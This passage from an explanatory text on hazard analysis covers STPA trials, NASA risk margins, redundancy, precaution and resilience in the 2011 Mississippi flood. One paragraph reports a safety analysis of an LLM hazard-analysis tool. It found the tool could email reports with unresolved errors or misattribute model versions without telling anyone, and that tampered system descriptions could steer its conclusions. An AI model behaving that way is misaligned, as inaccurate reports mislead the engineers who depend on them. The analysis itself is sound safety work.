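The *STPA Primer* claims that STPA finds every cause that other techniques find, and more. The best-known test comes from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), whose members include companies that run nuclear plants. EPRI's Ray Torok explained at a meeting recorded in the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013) that these companies found traditional failure analysis less effective than they wanted for digital controls, so EPRI compared several methods.

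One of its test cases was the digital control system for a steam turbine that drives a pump to force water into a reactor in an emergency. At a real plant, the turbine had run too fast although no component had failed. The control system did not receive its signal to start until the steam valve was 17% open, and by then steam was already reaching the turbine.

Thomas (2018), in *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*, calls EPRI's exercise a blind test because the analysts did not know about this event. Using STPA, they found that the controller could command more steam when the turbine was already spinning too fast. One possible cause they listed was a start signal that arrived late because someone had set the valve's position switch too high.

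This is good evidence that STPA can reveal a real design flaw that involves no broken part. But it is one flaw in one system, and Thomas reports only STPA's result, so his account does not show how much better it did than the other methods. In slides comparing four methods on a cooling system, Thomas (2020) says he selected the STPA results to show the differences. EPRI concluded that no single method was enough for digital systems, and then combined STPA with fault trees.

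Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, also ran a larger exercise for the American nuclear regulator, described in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021). Fifty-nine of the regulator's staff attended seminars and workshops. In the workshops, he randomly assigned participants to groups of two to eight and gave them descriptions of two real nuclear systems. Both systems contained flaws that professional teams had missed and that had led to real events, but the participants did not know this. Every group found real flaws, and groups of about four or more produced the most consistent results.

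The participants did not know the answers, but the exercise did not fairly compare STPA with other methods. Every group used STPA, so nobody knows what similar groups would have found with HAZOP or FMEA. The organisers had also chosen systems whose flaws traditional analysis had missed, which biased the comparison against the older methods. A fair trial would include flaws that traditional methods had caught and assign different methods at random. It would also count false alarms, because otherwise a group could do well by listing everything that might conceivably go wrong.

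EPRI's comparison was probably less independent than Thomas's 2021 report suggests. The report cites it as research "independent of developers of the STAMP/STPA method", but the record of the 2013 meeting lists a John Thomas among EPRI's representatives. The regulator's staff were interested in STPA but doubted that they could yet judge whether a company had performed it competently, especially if the company relied on it as the main proof that a system was safe.

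A trial in Finland was less favourable. Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, applied STPA to a backup cooling system for used fuel at the Loviisa nuclear plant, whose owner funded the project. The plant's existing risk assessment included 40 ways in which 27 components could fail, and Koivisto found them all. He also found scenarios similar to the assessment's four operator errors and described them in more detail. He does not say that he worked without seeing the assessment, and an analyst who had not seen it might have found fewer of the failures.

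Koivisto concluded that STPA's benefits did not justify its use in the Loviisa risk assessment. FMEA was probably a more efficient way to find single broken parts, and the cooling system was simple, with valves that people operated by hand. His result is compatible with EPRI's, because software and automatic controls give a correctly working part more ways to do the wrong thing. STPA therefore seems most useful for complex digital systems, though one study of a simple system cannot show how large the difference is.

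### Language models as hazard analysts

STPA is slow because analysts must ask the same questions about every command, so researchers have begun to use language models for the work. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested models on parts of real analyses that engineers and researchers had produced. The testers, from a student solar-car team and the University of Toronto, report that the models completed the tasks with high accuracy.

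Testing a model against existing analyses mainly shows whether it can do what human analysts did. It is less useful for showing whether the model would find hazards they missed, since a correct new hazard would not appear in their analyses. Comparing the model's list with flaws that later caused real events, as in EPRI's test, would be more informative. Here too, the analysis would have to be blind to the events, which is difficult to ensure if the model's training data included accounts of them. Language models have improved greatly since this study appeared in March 2025, so its results probably understate what current models can do.

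A model can also introduce hazards into the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of a language-model tool that itself performs STPA. The analysis found that the tool could mislead engineers, for example by emailing a report with unresolved errors or by attributing two parts of one analysis to different versions of the model without notifying anyone. Someone could also tamper with the system description to steer the model's conclusions. The developers analysed their own tool, so the results are useful as a list of precautions but do not measure how often such problems occur.

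A model is well suited to HAZOP and STPA because it can work through thousands of routine questions without fatigue. It still needs accurate information about the plant. If that information left out the new cleaning fluid, the model could only list other vapours as a general possibility, and an engineer would have to check whether any were present.

### Why nobody can finish the search

Even with better methods and faster analysts, safety managers must decide when to stop looking for hazards. Lindhout, Kingston-Howlett and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing unknown risk*, argue from experience in the Dutch chemical industry that this search can never be finished. They point out that major accidents often do not match the scenarios companies had prepared for, and that the rate of major accidents in the Netherlands has stopped falling after a long decline. They think this mismatch explains much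 of the stall. It may, but ageing equipment or poorer maintenance could also keep the rate from falling, even if every company had a complete list of hazards.

Companies could close part of the gap by correcting flaws in their assessments. Some let one extreme accident represent a group of similar ones, which hides smaller, more likely accidents. Others look only for single failures, or list a scenario and then dismiss it as too unlikely to treat. More fundamentally, Lindhout and colleagues point out that plants keep changing, so new scenarios keep appearing. They compare an ordinary assessment to a snapshot and say that companies need a film. The saline factory could have had a complete list of hazards in February and still have missed a serious one by April. Besides a better annual review, it needed a rule that anyone who changes something in the hall must ask what else has changed there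 recently.

In *Unknown Risk*, Lindhout (2019) proposes a five-step scale from well-understood hazards to complete mysteries. He advises companies to control well-understood hazards, investigate partly understood ones, and watch for patterns among those they can barely describe. For complete mysteries, he can suggest little more than staying curious. The scale could help a manager decide what to do with a vague worry, but it doesn't require anyone to reach its end, so it has no rule for when to stop searching.

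A company could stop searching for hazards when another week of searching would cost more than the losses it expects to prevent. This rule works reasonably well for common, minor problems but badly for catastrophes, because a single late discovery could prevent greater losses than all the earlier ones combined.

Searching longer also makes the list harder to use. Koivisto obtained a large number of scenarios even from a simple cooling system, and STPA has no built-in way of ranking them. The total also depends on how finely an analyst divides similar causes, so a longer list is not necessarily more complete. Torok similarly complained that engineers using FMEA examine many component failures that have no effect on safety. He suggested that analysts who started from the accidents they wanted to prevent might cut a 1,000-page FMEA to 100 pages, though his figures were only illustrative.

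Suppose a search adds 400 entries to the saline factory's register, of which four describe serious hazards. If engineers need half a day to check each entry, they will spend 200 working days finding the four. They could start with the hazards that seem most likely and harmful, but that would require the same kind of probability estimates that critics of risk-based management distrust.

Using several methods helps because each draws attention to different hazards. A HAZOP team that follows pipes may miss something that spreads through the air. STPA analysts who concentrate on commands may think too little about how a metal corrodes. FMEA analysts would start with the metal part but might not ask whether a working part could receive the wrong command. Still, people who share a false belief can carry it from one method to the next. Boeing's engineers could have used any of these methods and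 still assumed that the 737's tear straps would stop a crack.

Some hazards also become visible only when people use a system in the real world. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) discusses this problem for self-driving cars, whose designers cannot list every situation the cars will meet on public roads. Gansch and Adee, researchers at the engineering company Bosch, compare a designer's model to an astronomer's model of two planets. The astronomer can measure the planets' positions more and more precisely, but will discover a third planet only when the first two move in a way the model cannot explain.

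Gansch and Adee recommend that designers first avoid unnecessary complexity and restrict where the cars can drive. They doubt that backup systems can protect much against hazards missing from the designers' model, because designers can build in only what they know. They think observing the cars in use is more promising, because engineers can correct the model after a surprise. That works if the first surprise is a near miss, but it is a poor way to discover a hazard that kills people the first time it appears.

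## Margins, layers of defence and precaution

Some protections work regardless of what causes the failure. The strong building at the chemical plant would contain a leak from any cause, and a three-week stock of saline would have kept hospitals supplied while engineers searched for gas. People can benefit from such protection without identifying the hazard first, but they still have to decide how much of it to buy.

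### A margin on the calculated risk

Engineers routinely keep reserves of money, time and weight on a project because they expect to have overlooked something. They have seldom added a similar margin to the calculated chance of an accident. In its report for 2014, NASA's safety advisory panel warned that the real risk of the agency's new rocket and capsule could be significantly higher than the calculated risk, especially on early flights, and asked for "a healthy margin". Benjamin and colleagues developed a method for setting such a margin.

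NASA first chooses a threshold, the highest total risk it will tolerate when a system enters service. That total includes risks that analysts have missed or underrated. Analysts can calculate only the known part, so they add a multiple of it to stand for the rest. If K is the known risk, m the multiple and T the threshold, then

K × (1 + m) ≤ T, or K ≤ T / (1 + m)

With a threshold of 1 in 150 and a multiple of 4, the calculated risk can be at most 1 in 750, which leaves four-fifths of the allowed risk for whatever the analysts got wrong.

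| Multiple added | Conditions | Highest calculated risk if the threshold is 1 in 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same or an equivalent system has flown at least 125 times, and its risk has levelled off | 1 in 150 |
| 1 | New system with little time pressure and no significantly new technology; safety comes before cost and schedule; managers listen to staff | 1 in 300 |
| 2 | Moderate time pressure, with cost and schedule at least as important as safety; or heavy time pressure and new technology, but with safety first and managers who listen | 1 in 450 |
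| 4 | Heavy time pressure and new technology, with cost or schedule at least as important as safety and a hierarchical management | 1 in 750 |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, technology well beyond past experience, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, and a very hierarchical management | 1 in 1,500 |

The multiples are based mainly on the early flights of a few launch systems: Delta for the multiple of 1, Atlas for 2, the Space Shuttle for 4, and Soyuz and Molniya for 9. With so few programmes, nobody can separate the effect of time pressure from that of new technology or bad management. The multiple of 1 is also a cautious choice, higher than Delta's own record would suggest, as that record showed almost no extra risk.

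Some support comes from outside space flight. Reactor accidents suggest a similar gap, and one method for estimating human error assumes that a constant shortage of time makes mistakes up to five times as likely. But Benjamin and colleagues warn that most of their data come from space programmes, and they offer the multiples as a guide. They also require the known risk to come from a full probabilistic risk assessment, so a company whose analysts left out fires and floods to save money can't correct the omission by multiplying the result by five.

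The method also depends on managers assessing themselves honestly. Two projects can have the same new technology and heavy time pressure, and differ only in whether managers put safety first and listen to their staff. The better-managed project is allowed a calculated risk of up to 1 in 450, while the other must reach 1 in 750. Few managers would write down that they put the schedule first, so somebody outside the project should choose the multiple.

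More seriously, the margin shrinks in proportion to the known risk. Benjamin and colleagues justify this by pointing out that repairs often protect against more than the accident that prompted them, though they acknowledge that narrow repairs do not. After the loss of Columbia, for example, NASA began photographing the Shuttle's heat shield in orbit to look for foam damage, and the photographs would also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. The chemical plant's special valve is a narrow repair. It removes the listed accident completely, so the known risk and any margin proportional to it fall to zero, although the unlisted risks still cost $4 million a year. An assessor who used the method would need to keep the old margin until someone showed that a change had reduced the unlisted risks too.

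NASA's system safety handbook (2014) shows how the limit on calculated risk should change over time. A crewed system starts with a total risk threshold of 0.008. Its unlisted or underrated risks are taken to be as large as the known ones, so its calculated risk may be at most 0.004. By the 125th flight, the margin has disappeared and the limit has tightened to 0.002, and NASA expects the system to meet its long-term goal.

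However, the handbook derives that threshold from what engineers could achieve. It takes the Shuttle's known risk of 0.02, doubles it to allow for missed risks, and multiplies by 0.2 because an escape system should save the crew in about four accidents out of five. Dividing the threshold by two to get the limit on calculated risk then cancels the doubling. If the missed risks had been four times the known ones, the threshold would have risen to 0.02, but the limit would still have been 0.004. The margin makes a design safer only if NASA sets the threshold independently, by deciding how much risk a crew should face.

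NASA's experience with commercial spacecraft shows how hard such thresholds are to apply. NASA required SpaceX and Boeing to keep the chance of losing a crew to no more than 1 in 270 over a 210-day mission, but its safety panel doubted that either company could do so, according to Aviation Week's *NASA Aiming for Safer Space Taxis With Analytical Risk Assessment*. A multiple of 4 would have lowered the limit on calculated risk to 1 in 1,350. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NASA had no consistent way to assess this measure.

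NASA still recommends adding a margin. In the *NASA Risk Management Handbook*, Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues (2024) give the example of a calculated 1 in 100 chance of losing a crew. Adding a margin of 4 times that risk raises it to 1 in 20. They apply the same idea to budgets. If analysts expect a programme to cost $2 billion based on known risks, but programmes of similar novelty and urgency have cost $3 billion, managers should hold $1 billion in reserve. However, Benjamin and colleagues cite a study of 34 NASA missions which found that managers had become no better at estimating cost reserves in 20 years.

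### Safety factors

Structural engineers have long used margins. A safety factor is the load a part can carry divided by the greatest load engineers expect it to face. American rules generally require an airliner's structure to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. The extra strength protects against weak metal, an unusually violent gust or a mistake in the calculations, without anyone having to predict which will occur.

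A safety factor protects only against the kind of failure it was calculated for. If the saline factory's floor can carry 15 tonnes and the managers expect a load of 10, the floor can hold a tank heavier than planned, but the extra strength doesn't help when vapour sets off a gas detector.

A safety factor multiplies an estimate, which may be badly wrong. At Fukushima Daiichi, the ground under reactors 1 to 4 was about 10 metres above the sea, 1.6 times the height of the largest tsunami TEPCO expected. At Onagawa, the ground was less than 1.1 times as high as the tsunami its engineers expected. The 2011 tsunami flooded Fukushima Daiichi but left Onagawa almost undamaged, because Onagawa's smaller margin was added to a better estimate.

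### Removing the hazard

In the 1970s Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, argued that engineers should try to remove a hazard before adding equipment to control it. His slogan was "What you don't have, can't leak." Engineers call this inherently safer design. They can keep less of a dangerous substance, use it at a lower temperature or pressure, replace it with a safer one, or simplify the plant so that people have fewer chances to make mistakes.

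The Bhopal disaster shows why storing less of a hazardous substance protects against causes of failure nobody has listed. In 1984 a pesticide plant in the Indian city released about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas, and killed thousands of people. The plant made the chemical as an intermediate in pesticide production and stored it in bulk for convenience. If workers had used it as fast as they made it, no broken valve, failed cooler or human error could have released so much.

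Removing a hazard can make the equipment that guards against it unnecessary. The saline factory needs gas detectors because a gas pipe runs through its filling hall. If the managers switched to electric heating, they could remove the pipe and the detectors, so the cleaning fluid could no longer set the detectors off. But the factory would then depend more on an electricity supply that has failed three times in twenty years. Replacing one substance with another can also introduce a new hazard, as happened when the factory changed its cleaning fluid.

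An American military standard ranks removing hazards first, followed by changes that reduce them, safety devices, warnings, and finally procedures and protective clothing. NASA's 2014 handbook says that all of these are promising but that this order is not always right, and that analysts should compare the measures' effects on the particular system.

Inherently safer design can also be efficient. For example, keeping less of a toxic chemical in stock is both cheaper and safer. But keeping less saline saves money while leaving hospitals vulnerable to shortages, so managers need to ask whether each stock creates danger or protects against it.

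### Layers of defence

Hazards that engineers can't remove need barriers. Defence in depth uses several layers, each meant to work if the ones before it fail. A typical American reactor holds its fuel in sealed metal tubes, inside a steel vessel, inside a containment building. At Three Mile Island, the containment building kept in almost all the radioactive material, although its designers had not foreseen how the operators would misread a leak.

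In *Chasing the Black Swan*, Jones (2023) describes how the Atomic Weapons Establishment applies this idea to British nuclear warheads. He considers independent layers better protection against unknown flaws than a numerical risk assessment, because an assessment relies on what the assessors already understand. The establishment uses both, since the public also expects to know how large the risk is.

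Jones ranks layers that depend on physical laws first, layers that depend on good engineering second, and human procedures last. To protect a generator from floodwater, the saline factory could put the generator on the roof, install a drainage pump, or tell staff to close a watertight door. The roof is the most dependable option because it relies on gravity. According to Jones, the best way to make two layers independent is to base them on different concepts, and the weakest is to use different materials in the same design. A second fuel pump from another manufacturer adds some protection to the generator, but dirty fuel could stop both pumps. A battery avoids this problem because it does not use fuel.

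He also recommends a few strong layers over many weak ones, because each added layer makes the whole harder to understand. This is an experienced practitioner's considered view, but he doesn't test it against an alternative. British warheads have had no major safety accident, but he says this record comes nowhere near proving that they meet their safety standards.

American nuclear plants added another kind of defence after Fukushima. In March 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered operators to prepare for an external disaster that cut off all alternating-current power and normal access to cooling water at every reactor on a site. The plants rely first on installed equipment, such as batteries. Workers then connect portable pumps and generators kept on site, and centres in Memphis and Phoenix can send more within 24 hours.

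This equipment is useful because operators plan around what the reactor has lost, whatever the cause. A portable pump can cool the fuel after a flood, an earthquake or a disaster nobody has described. But engineers still need a list of hazards to decide which floods and earthquakes the storage buildings must survive. People must also be able to reach the equipment and have several hours to use it. It would have been useless at Chernobyl, where the reactor's power surged within seconds.

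### Why backups disappoint

Redundancy means giving a system more than one part that can do the same job. It helps far less when the parts share a weakness, as the factory's two fuel pumps did. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) collects cases in which backups failed together. In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost power in all four engines. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault. The engines restarted after the aircraft descended out of the ash.

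The shared cause can also be a design or a person. On the first Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, a guidance computer shut down when it produced a number too large for it to handle. The identical backup shut down within milliseconds of it, for the same reason. On a Lockheed L-1011 airliner, the same maintenance staff left the O-rings out of the oil lines on all three engines.

Backups also need something to detect a failure and switch them on. The saline factory's changeover switch is three times as likely to fail as its two fuel pumps are to fail together, so a third pump would hardly help. Engineers can't give every switch a backup, because something would then have to choose between the switches. Sometimes a person makes the choice, as in January 1989, when the crew of a Boeing 737 shut down the working engine after the other had failed, and the aircraft crashed near Kegworth in England.

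An extra part can even make a system more dangerous. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The engines fail independently. With n engines, the chance of disaster is

1 − (0.99ⁿ − 0.09ⁿ)

Here 0.99ⁿ is the chance that no engine explodes, and 0.09ⁿ is the chance that they all stop without exploding. One engine gives a 10% risk of disaster, two give 2.8%, three give 3.0% and four give 3.9%. The second engine greatly reduces the risk, but each one after that adds more risk from explosions than it removes from loss of power. Boeing used the same reasoning, with far lower probabilities, to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines.

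Downer's most important point is that independence is a judgement. To make two devices different, engineers have to decide which differences matter. They can use different software and suppliers but still design both devices around the same assumptions about normal weather. Two jet engines of quite different design may both withstand a four-pound bird and both fail when they ingest a 20-pound swan. Regulators also disagree about what counts as separate. American and European officials had identically worded rules on keeping the Boeing 747-400's backup wiring apart, but the Europeans read them more strictly and made Boeing redesign the wiring.

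Backups are still useful. Experiments suggest that devices of different design are safer together than identical ones, though less safe than they would be if they failed independently. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across oceans must have a different person do the same maintenance job on each engine, which would have prevented the mistake on the L-1011. But it is hard to calculate how much backups help. An engineer can often tell that a backup makes failure less likely without being able to show that it makes failure a thousand times less likely.

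### Deciding without probabilities

Governments face a similar difficulty when they regulate a technology whose dangers nobody can estimate, and one response is the precautionary principle. Under the version in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions require anyone who proposes an activity to show that it is safe. Oehmen and Kwakkel place the principle among methods for situations where people neither know what could happen nor agree on what matters most.

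Managers who can describe the possible outcomes but not their probabilities can use the minimax regret rule. An option's regret is how much worse its outcome is than that of the best option in the same circumstances. The manager finds each option's largest regret and chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose keeping three weeks' stock costs the saline factory £200,000 a year. If it kept only two days' stock, a long stoppage would cost it £2 million in compensation to hospitals. The managers believe that long stoppages happen once in twenty years.

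| | Cost in a normal year | Cost in a year with a long stoppage | Expected cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two days' stock | £0 | £2 million | £100,000 | £1.8 million |
| Three weeks' stock | £200,000 | £200,000 | £200,000 | £200,000 |

A manager who minimises expected cost chooses two days' stock, and one who minimises the largest regret chooses three weeks'. The second manager doesn't need to trust the estimate that long stoppages happen once in twenty years, which is an advantage if it is a guess. But that manager would keep three weeks' stock even if long stoppages happened once in a million years, which would waste money.

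The table describes effects instead of causes, so it covers a stoppage caused by cleaning fluid even though nobody had thought of that cause. It would not cover contaminated saline, which might ruin three weeks' stock as easily as two days'. Minimax regret can therefore protect against an unlisted cause, but only if somebody has listed the kind of harm that cause does.

Robust decision making takes this further with computer simulation. As Oehmen and Kwakkel describe it, analysts propose several plans and test each one in many possible futures. They use machine learning to find the conditions in which a plan fails, then revise the plan and test it again. The factory's managers might find that one week's stock is enough unless a stoppage coincides with a late delivery of bags, and then look for a second supplier. Analysts can also decide in advance what would make them change a plan, such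 as two long stoppages in a year.

One common measure of success is the share of simulated futures in which a plan performs acceptably. This measure implicitly depends on probabilities, because a plan that works in 90 futures out of 100 is impressive only if the ten failures are no more likely than the rest. Oehmen and Kwakkel advise analysts to look at regret as well. Both measures depend on which futures the analysts simulate, so the search for weaknesses is more valuable than the final score.

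### Objections to precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. The saline factory could refuse to install gas detectors until somebody proved that false alarms would never stop production. It would then have no warning of a gas leak, and nobody has proved that this is safe either. People who think the principle gives clear advice are usually considering only one of the dangers.

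This is a decisive objection to a rule that bans anything with an unproven risk, but it is much weaker against a narrower rule. Sunstein himself supports special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that people consider what the precautions cost and what new risks they create. Portable pumps at a nuclear plant easily meet that test, because they cost little compared with a meltdown and create few new dangers. Closing the plant is a harder case, because something else has to supply the electricity.

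The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a broader case against precaution in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that people learn what is dangerous largely by trial and error, so a government that permits no trial without proof of safety also prevents discoveries that would make life safer. He added that richer societies are generally healthier, and that money spent on imaginary dangers cannot be spent on real ones.

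Trial and error works well when the errors are small. Rocket engineers made their designs much more reliable by fixing each fault after it destroyed a rocket, but nobody can develop safe nuclear warheads by learning from accidental explosions. Jones therefore puts prevention ahead of plans for coping with accidents. Wildavsky's point about wealth is a good reason to compare precautions by cost, but accidents destroy wealth too, as BP found after Deepwater Horizon.

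NASA's multiples suggest a way to combine caution with learning. A new system starts with a large margin, which engineers reduce to zero as flights reveal the faults they had missed. This gives Wildavsky's critics protection while ignorance is greatest, but still lets experience remove the margin, as his supporters want. It requires enough trials, however, and a system that flies twice a year would take more than 60 years to complete 125 flights.

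The remaining objection is that a margin against the unknown has no natural limit. If 1.5 times the expected load is good, a cautious engineer can always ask for twice or ten times, and no evidence could show that the request is excessive. Jones asks how much effort is enough for warheads, and answers only that it should match the possible harm.

Managers can often set a limit on precaution without knowing how large the unknown risk is, by calculating how large it would have to be to justify the expense. Unlisted risks large enough to justify the chemical plant's strong building are plausible for a new plant built in a hurry, but doubtful for one that closely copies an old plant. The saline factory's larger stock pays for itself if long stoppages happen more often than once in ten years. Its managers may not know whether the true figure is once in 20 years or once in 50, but neither would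 justify the cost.

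## Resilience and high-reliability organisations

Managers have to put a margin or a barrier in place before anything goes wrong, and guess what it will have to withstand. People can also deal with a surprise as it happens. For example, the saline factory's staff might have borrowed a filling line from a competitor or asked hospitals which wards could wait. Safety researchers call this resilience, a system's ability to adapt and to keep or regain its function after a disturbance, including one nobody foresaw.

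Some engineers had treated resilience as the probability that conditions will push a system past a point of no return. Park, Seager and colleagues (2013) argued in *Integrating risk and resilience approaches to catastrophe management in engineering systems* that this confuses resilience with risk. They described resilience as something a system does, through a repeating cycle of sensing, anticipation, learning and adaptation. Two factories might have identical pumps, tanks and detectors, yet one could recover in a day and the other in a week because staff at the faster one notice problems early and tell each other, a difference that an engineer inspecting only the equipment would miss. Park and colleagues wanted organisations to use this approach alongside risk analysis, and used the 2011 Mississippi flood to illustrate its successes and difficulties.

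### The Mississippi flood of 2011

Until 1927, engineers on the lower Mississippi relied on levees alone and raised them after each flood. That year the river broke through, covered 16.8 million acres and killed between 150 and 500 people by most estimates. Engineers then added floodways, land that they can flood on purpose to lower the river elsewhere. In the 1950s they designed the whole system around a hypothetical flood. Government forecasters took three severe storms from 1937, 1950 and 1938, increased the runoff from one, moved another 90 miles north, and assumed they struck in quick succession. The resulting flood was about 25% larger than the one in 1927.

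*Divine Providence* (Camillo, 2012) recounts in detail what happened when a flood approaching that size arrived. Camillo was the official historian of the Mississippi River Commission, which oversees the defences, and attended many of the meetings he describes.

The hardest decision concerned the Birds Point–New Madrid floodway in Missouri. To open it, crews pump liquid explosive into pipes buried in a levee and blow a gap. Under the plan, they should have had the explosives ready before the river reached 60 feet on the gauge at Cairo, Illinois, where the Ohio joins the Mississippi. But people lived and farmed in the floodway, and Major General Michael Walsh, the commission's president, still hoped to spare it.

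| Time | Cairo gauge | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May, 15:00 | About 60 feet | Walsh orders the crews to prepare the explosives |
| 1 May, evening | About 60.5 feet | Lightning stops the work |
| 2 May, 05:00 | Nearly 61 feet | The crews start filling the pipes |
| 2 May, about 08:00 | About 61 feet | Forecasters raise the predicted peak from 61.5 to 63.5 feet |
| 2 May, 22:00 | 61.7 feet | The crews blow the levee |
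| 5 May, 07:00 | 59.6 feet | The river is nearly four feet below the predicted peak |

Nobody had allowed for lightning in the plan, and the crews lost most of a day to it. Then a towboat sat too deep in the water to reach part of the levee, so they brought in a shallower one. By the afternoon they were using up the explosive too fast. Jim Lloyd, who had helped write the plan, proposed shortening the gap from 11,000 feet to 9,000 and sending one crew ahead to prepare an outlet at the lower end. Another engineer checked and approved the idea. The floodway eventually took about 400,000 cubic feet of water a second, which was enough even though it was less than three-quarters of the design capacity.

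Officials opened the Bonnet Carré spillway in Louisiana on 9 May and the Morganza floodway on 14 May, according to the Mississippi Levee Board's *2011 Flood*. This was the first time they had used three floodways in one flood. The river covered 6.3 million acres, most of it land that engineers had set aside for flooding or never protected, and Camillo reports that nobody died.

The flood still did $2.8 billion of damage. The US Army Corps of Engineers spent nearly $60 million fighting it, and Congress approved $802 million for repairs (Sainz, 2013, *$2.8B damages in 2011 Mississippi River flood*). Farmers in the Birds Point floodway lost crops worth about $85 million. The Corps patched the levee there to 55 feet that autumn but did not restore its full height of 60.5 feet until 2012 (*Restoration and recommendations for flood-damaged bottomlands*, 2013).

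Estimates of the benefit are far larger and much less certain. Camillo says the defences prevented $110.6 billion of damage, not counting lost business. A later Corps report, described in KRCU's *More Than $2.8B In Damages From 2011 Flood* (2013), puts the figure at $234 billion. Both estimates come from organisations that run the defences and depend on what would have stood on the land without them. Some of the property that the levees saved was probably there because of them. Yu, Schoon and colleagues (2020), in *Toward General Principles for Resilience Engineering*, cite evidence that levees encourage people to build on flood plains and forget past floods, so the next flood large enough to overwhelm the levees does more harm.

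The flood is also weaker evidence for adaptation than it first appears. Its peak flow at Cairo was 89% of the imaginary flood's, so earlier engineers had planned for something worse. They had listed a scenario, calculated its size, bought the right to flood private land and buried the pipes. Without that preparation, Lloyd would have had nothing to improvise with. Adaptation mattered because the plan was wrong in its details, and because Walsh waited until the river had reached the level at which the crews should have finished preparing. His caution was understandable, but it used up time the planners had intended as a margin.

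### Four abilities and a stretched system

Erik Hollnagel, one of the founders of resilience engineering, gives a working definition of resilience in *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* (2011). A resilient system can adjust how it works before, during and after a disturbance, so that it keeps doing what people need. He divides this into four abilities, which closely match the cycle that Park and colleagues describe. The Mississippi flood provides an example of each.

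| Ability | Meaning | In the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | Act on a disturbance, with prepared measures or new ones | Crews shorten the gap when explosive runs low |
| Monitor | Watch the system and its surroundings | Patrols look for sand boils, where water forces its way up beside a levee |
| Learn | Change future behaviour because of past events | Engineers use measurements from a flood in 2008 |
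| Anticipate | Consider what may happen later | Forecasters predict the river's peak weeks ahead |

Learning from an earlier flood made a large practical difference near Vicksburg, Mississippi. During the 2008 flood, engineers had measured the river's depth and high-water marks every half mile. In early May 2011, they expected the river to pour over 28 miles of one levee for at least ten days, which might have destroyed it. When they studied the 2008 measurements more closely, they found that only about four miles would go under, which made a job that had seemed almost impossible manageable.

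An organisation can use the four abilities to look for weaknesses. A factory might, for example, monitor its pumps but never discuss near misses. The abilities are less helpful for deciding what to change. Yu and colleagues point out that researchers agree fairly well on what a resilient organisation can do, but their ideas about what makes it able to do so are scattered across many separate studies.

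The word "resilience" is also ambiguous. *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future* (Woods, 2015) distinguishes four uses of it: returning to normal after a shock, withstanding a wider range of shocks, extending a system's capacity when a surprise exceeds its limits, and remaining able to adapt over many years. A company that buys a stronger roof and one that trains its staff to improvise may both say they have invested in resilience.

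David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, is most interested in what he calls graceful extensibility, a system's ability to stretch when events push it past its limits. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018), he contrasts this with brittleness, in which a system works well up to its limits and then suddenly collapses. Every system has limits because its designers had finite money and knowledge. Beyond them, an extensible system gets worse slowly while people find extra capacity or give up less important goals.

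Engineers stretched the Mississippi defences in this way at Eagle Lake, which lies behind a levee north of Vicksburg. Water was seeping under the levee at a place called Buck Chute. At the flood's peak, the river would stand 32 feet above the ground on the protected side, and the engineers doubted that the levee could bear the pressure. They opened the gates of a nearby control structure to raise the lake over Buck Chute, so that the water's weight would counter the pressure and the difference in level would be only 19 feet. The levee held, and although the high water damaged piers and boathouses around the lake, this was a small loss compared with a broken levee.

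The engineers had to get permission to depart from the rules for operating the lake, and crews worked for days to build an earth bank and lay sand and clay over the weak spot. A utility that had cut its staff to the minimum might have had the same idea but not enough people to carry it out, because improvisation uses the spare capacity that cost-cutting removes.

### Measuring what a shock costs

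To compare two ways of spending money on resilience, managers need some measure of it. Earthquake engineers led by Michel Bruneau proposed the usual one in 2003. They plot how well a system works over time after a shock. The line drops and then climbs back as people repair the damage. If Q(t) is the share of normal function at time t, the total loss is the area between the line and full function:

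L = ∫ (1 − Q(t)) dt

from the shock to full recovery. A robust system has a shallow dip, and a system that recovers quickly has a narrow one.

At the saline factory, the function that matters is delivering saline to hospitals. The line stopped for six days. The table compares the managers' response with three others.

| Response | Deliveries | Loss, in days of normal supply |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver normally until the two days' stock runs out | 100% for two days, then nothing for four | 4 |
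| Ration the same stock from the start | One-third for six days | 4 |
| Deliver normally, then use half of a rival's capacity from the third day | 100% for two days, then 50% for four | 2 |
| Hold three weeks' stock | 100% for six days | 0 |

Rationing leaves the area unchanged at four days, but it might save lives because hospitals could keep the saline for the patients who need it most. An analyst could correct for this by giving more weight to the worst shortages, but somebody would have to decide how much more.

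A more serious problem is that the curve describes only one shock. Suppose that contamination ruins all the finished saline and stops the line for six days. The three weeks' stock is then useless, and the factory loses six days' supply. Using the rival's capacity from the third day cuts the loss to four days' supply. The contract with the rival is therefore better against contamination, although the larger stock is better against a false gas alarm. To give each option a single score, the managers would have to list the possible shocks and weight the loss from each by its probability, which means returning to Kaplan and Garrick's triplets. *Resilience of Complex Adaptive Systems* also associates quantitative methods with resilience to specific threats.

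As in the minimax regret example, the managers can partly avoid the problem by listing effects instead of causes, but they would still have to estimate how often each effect occurs before they could score their options.

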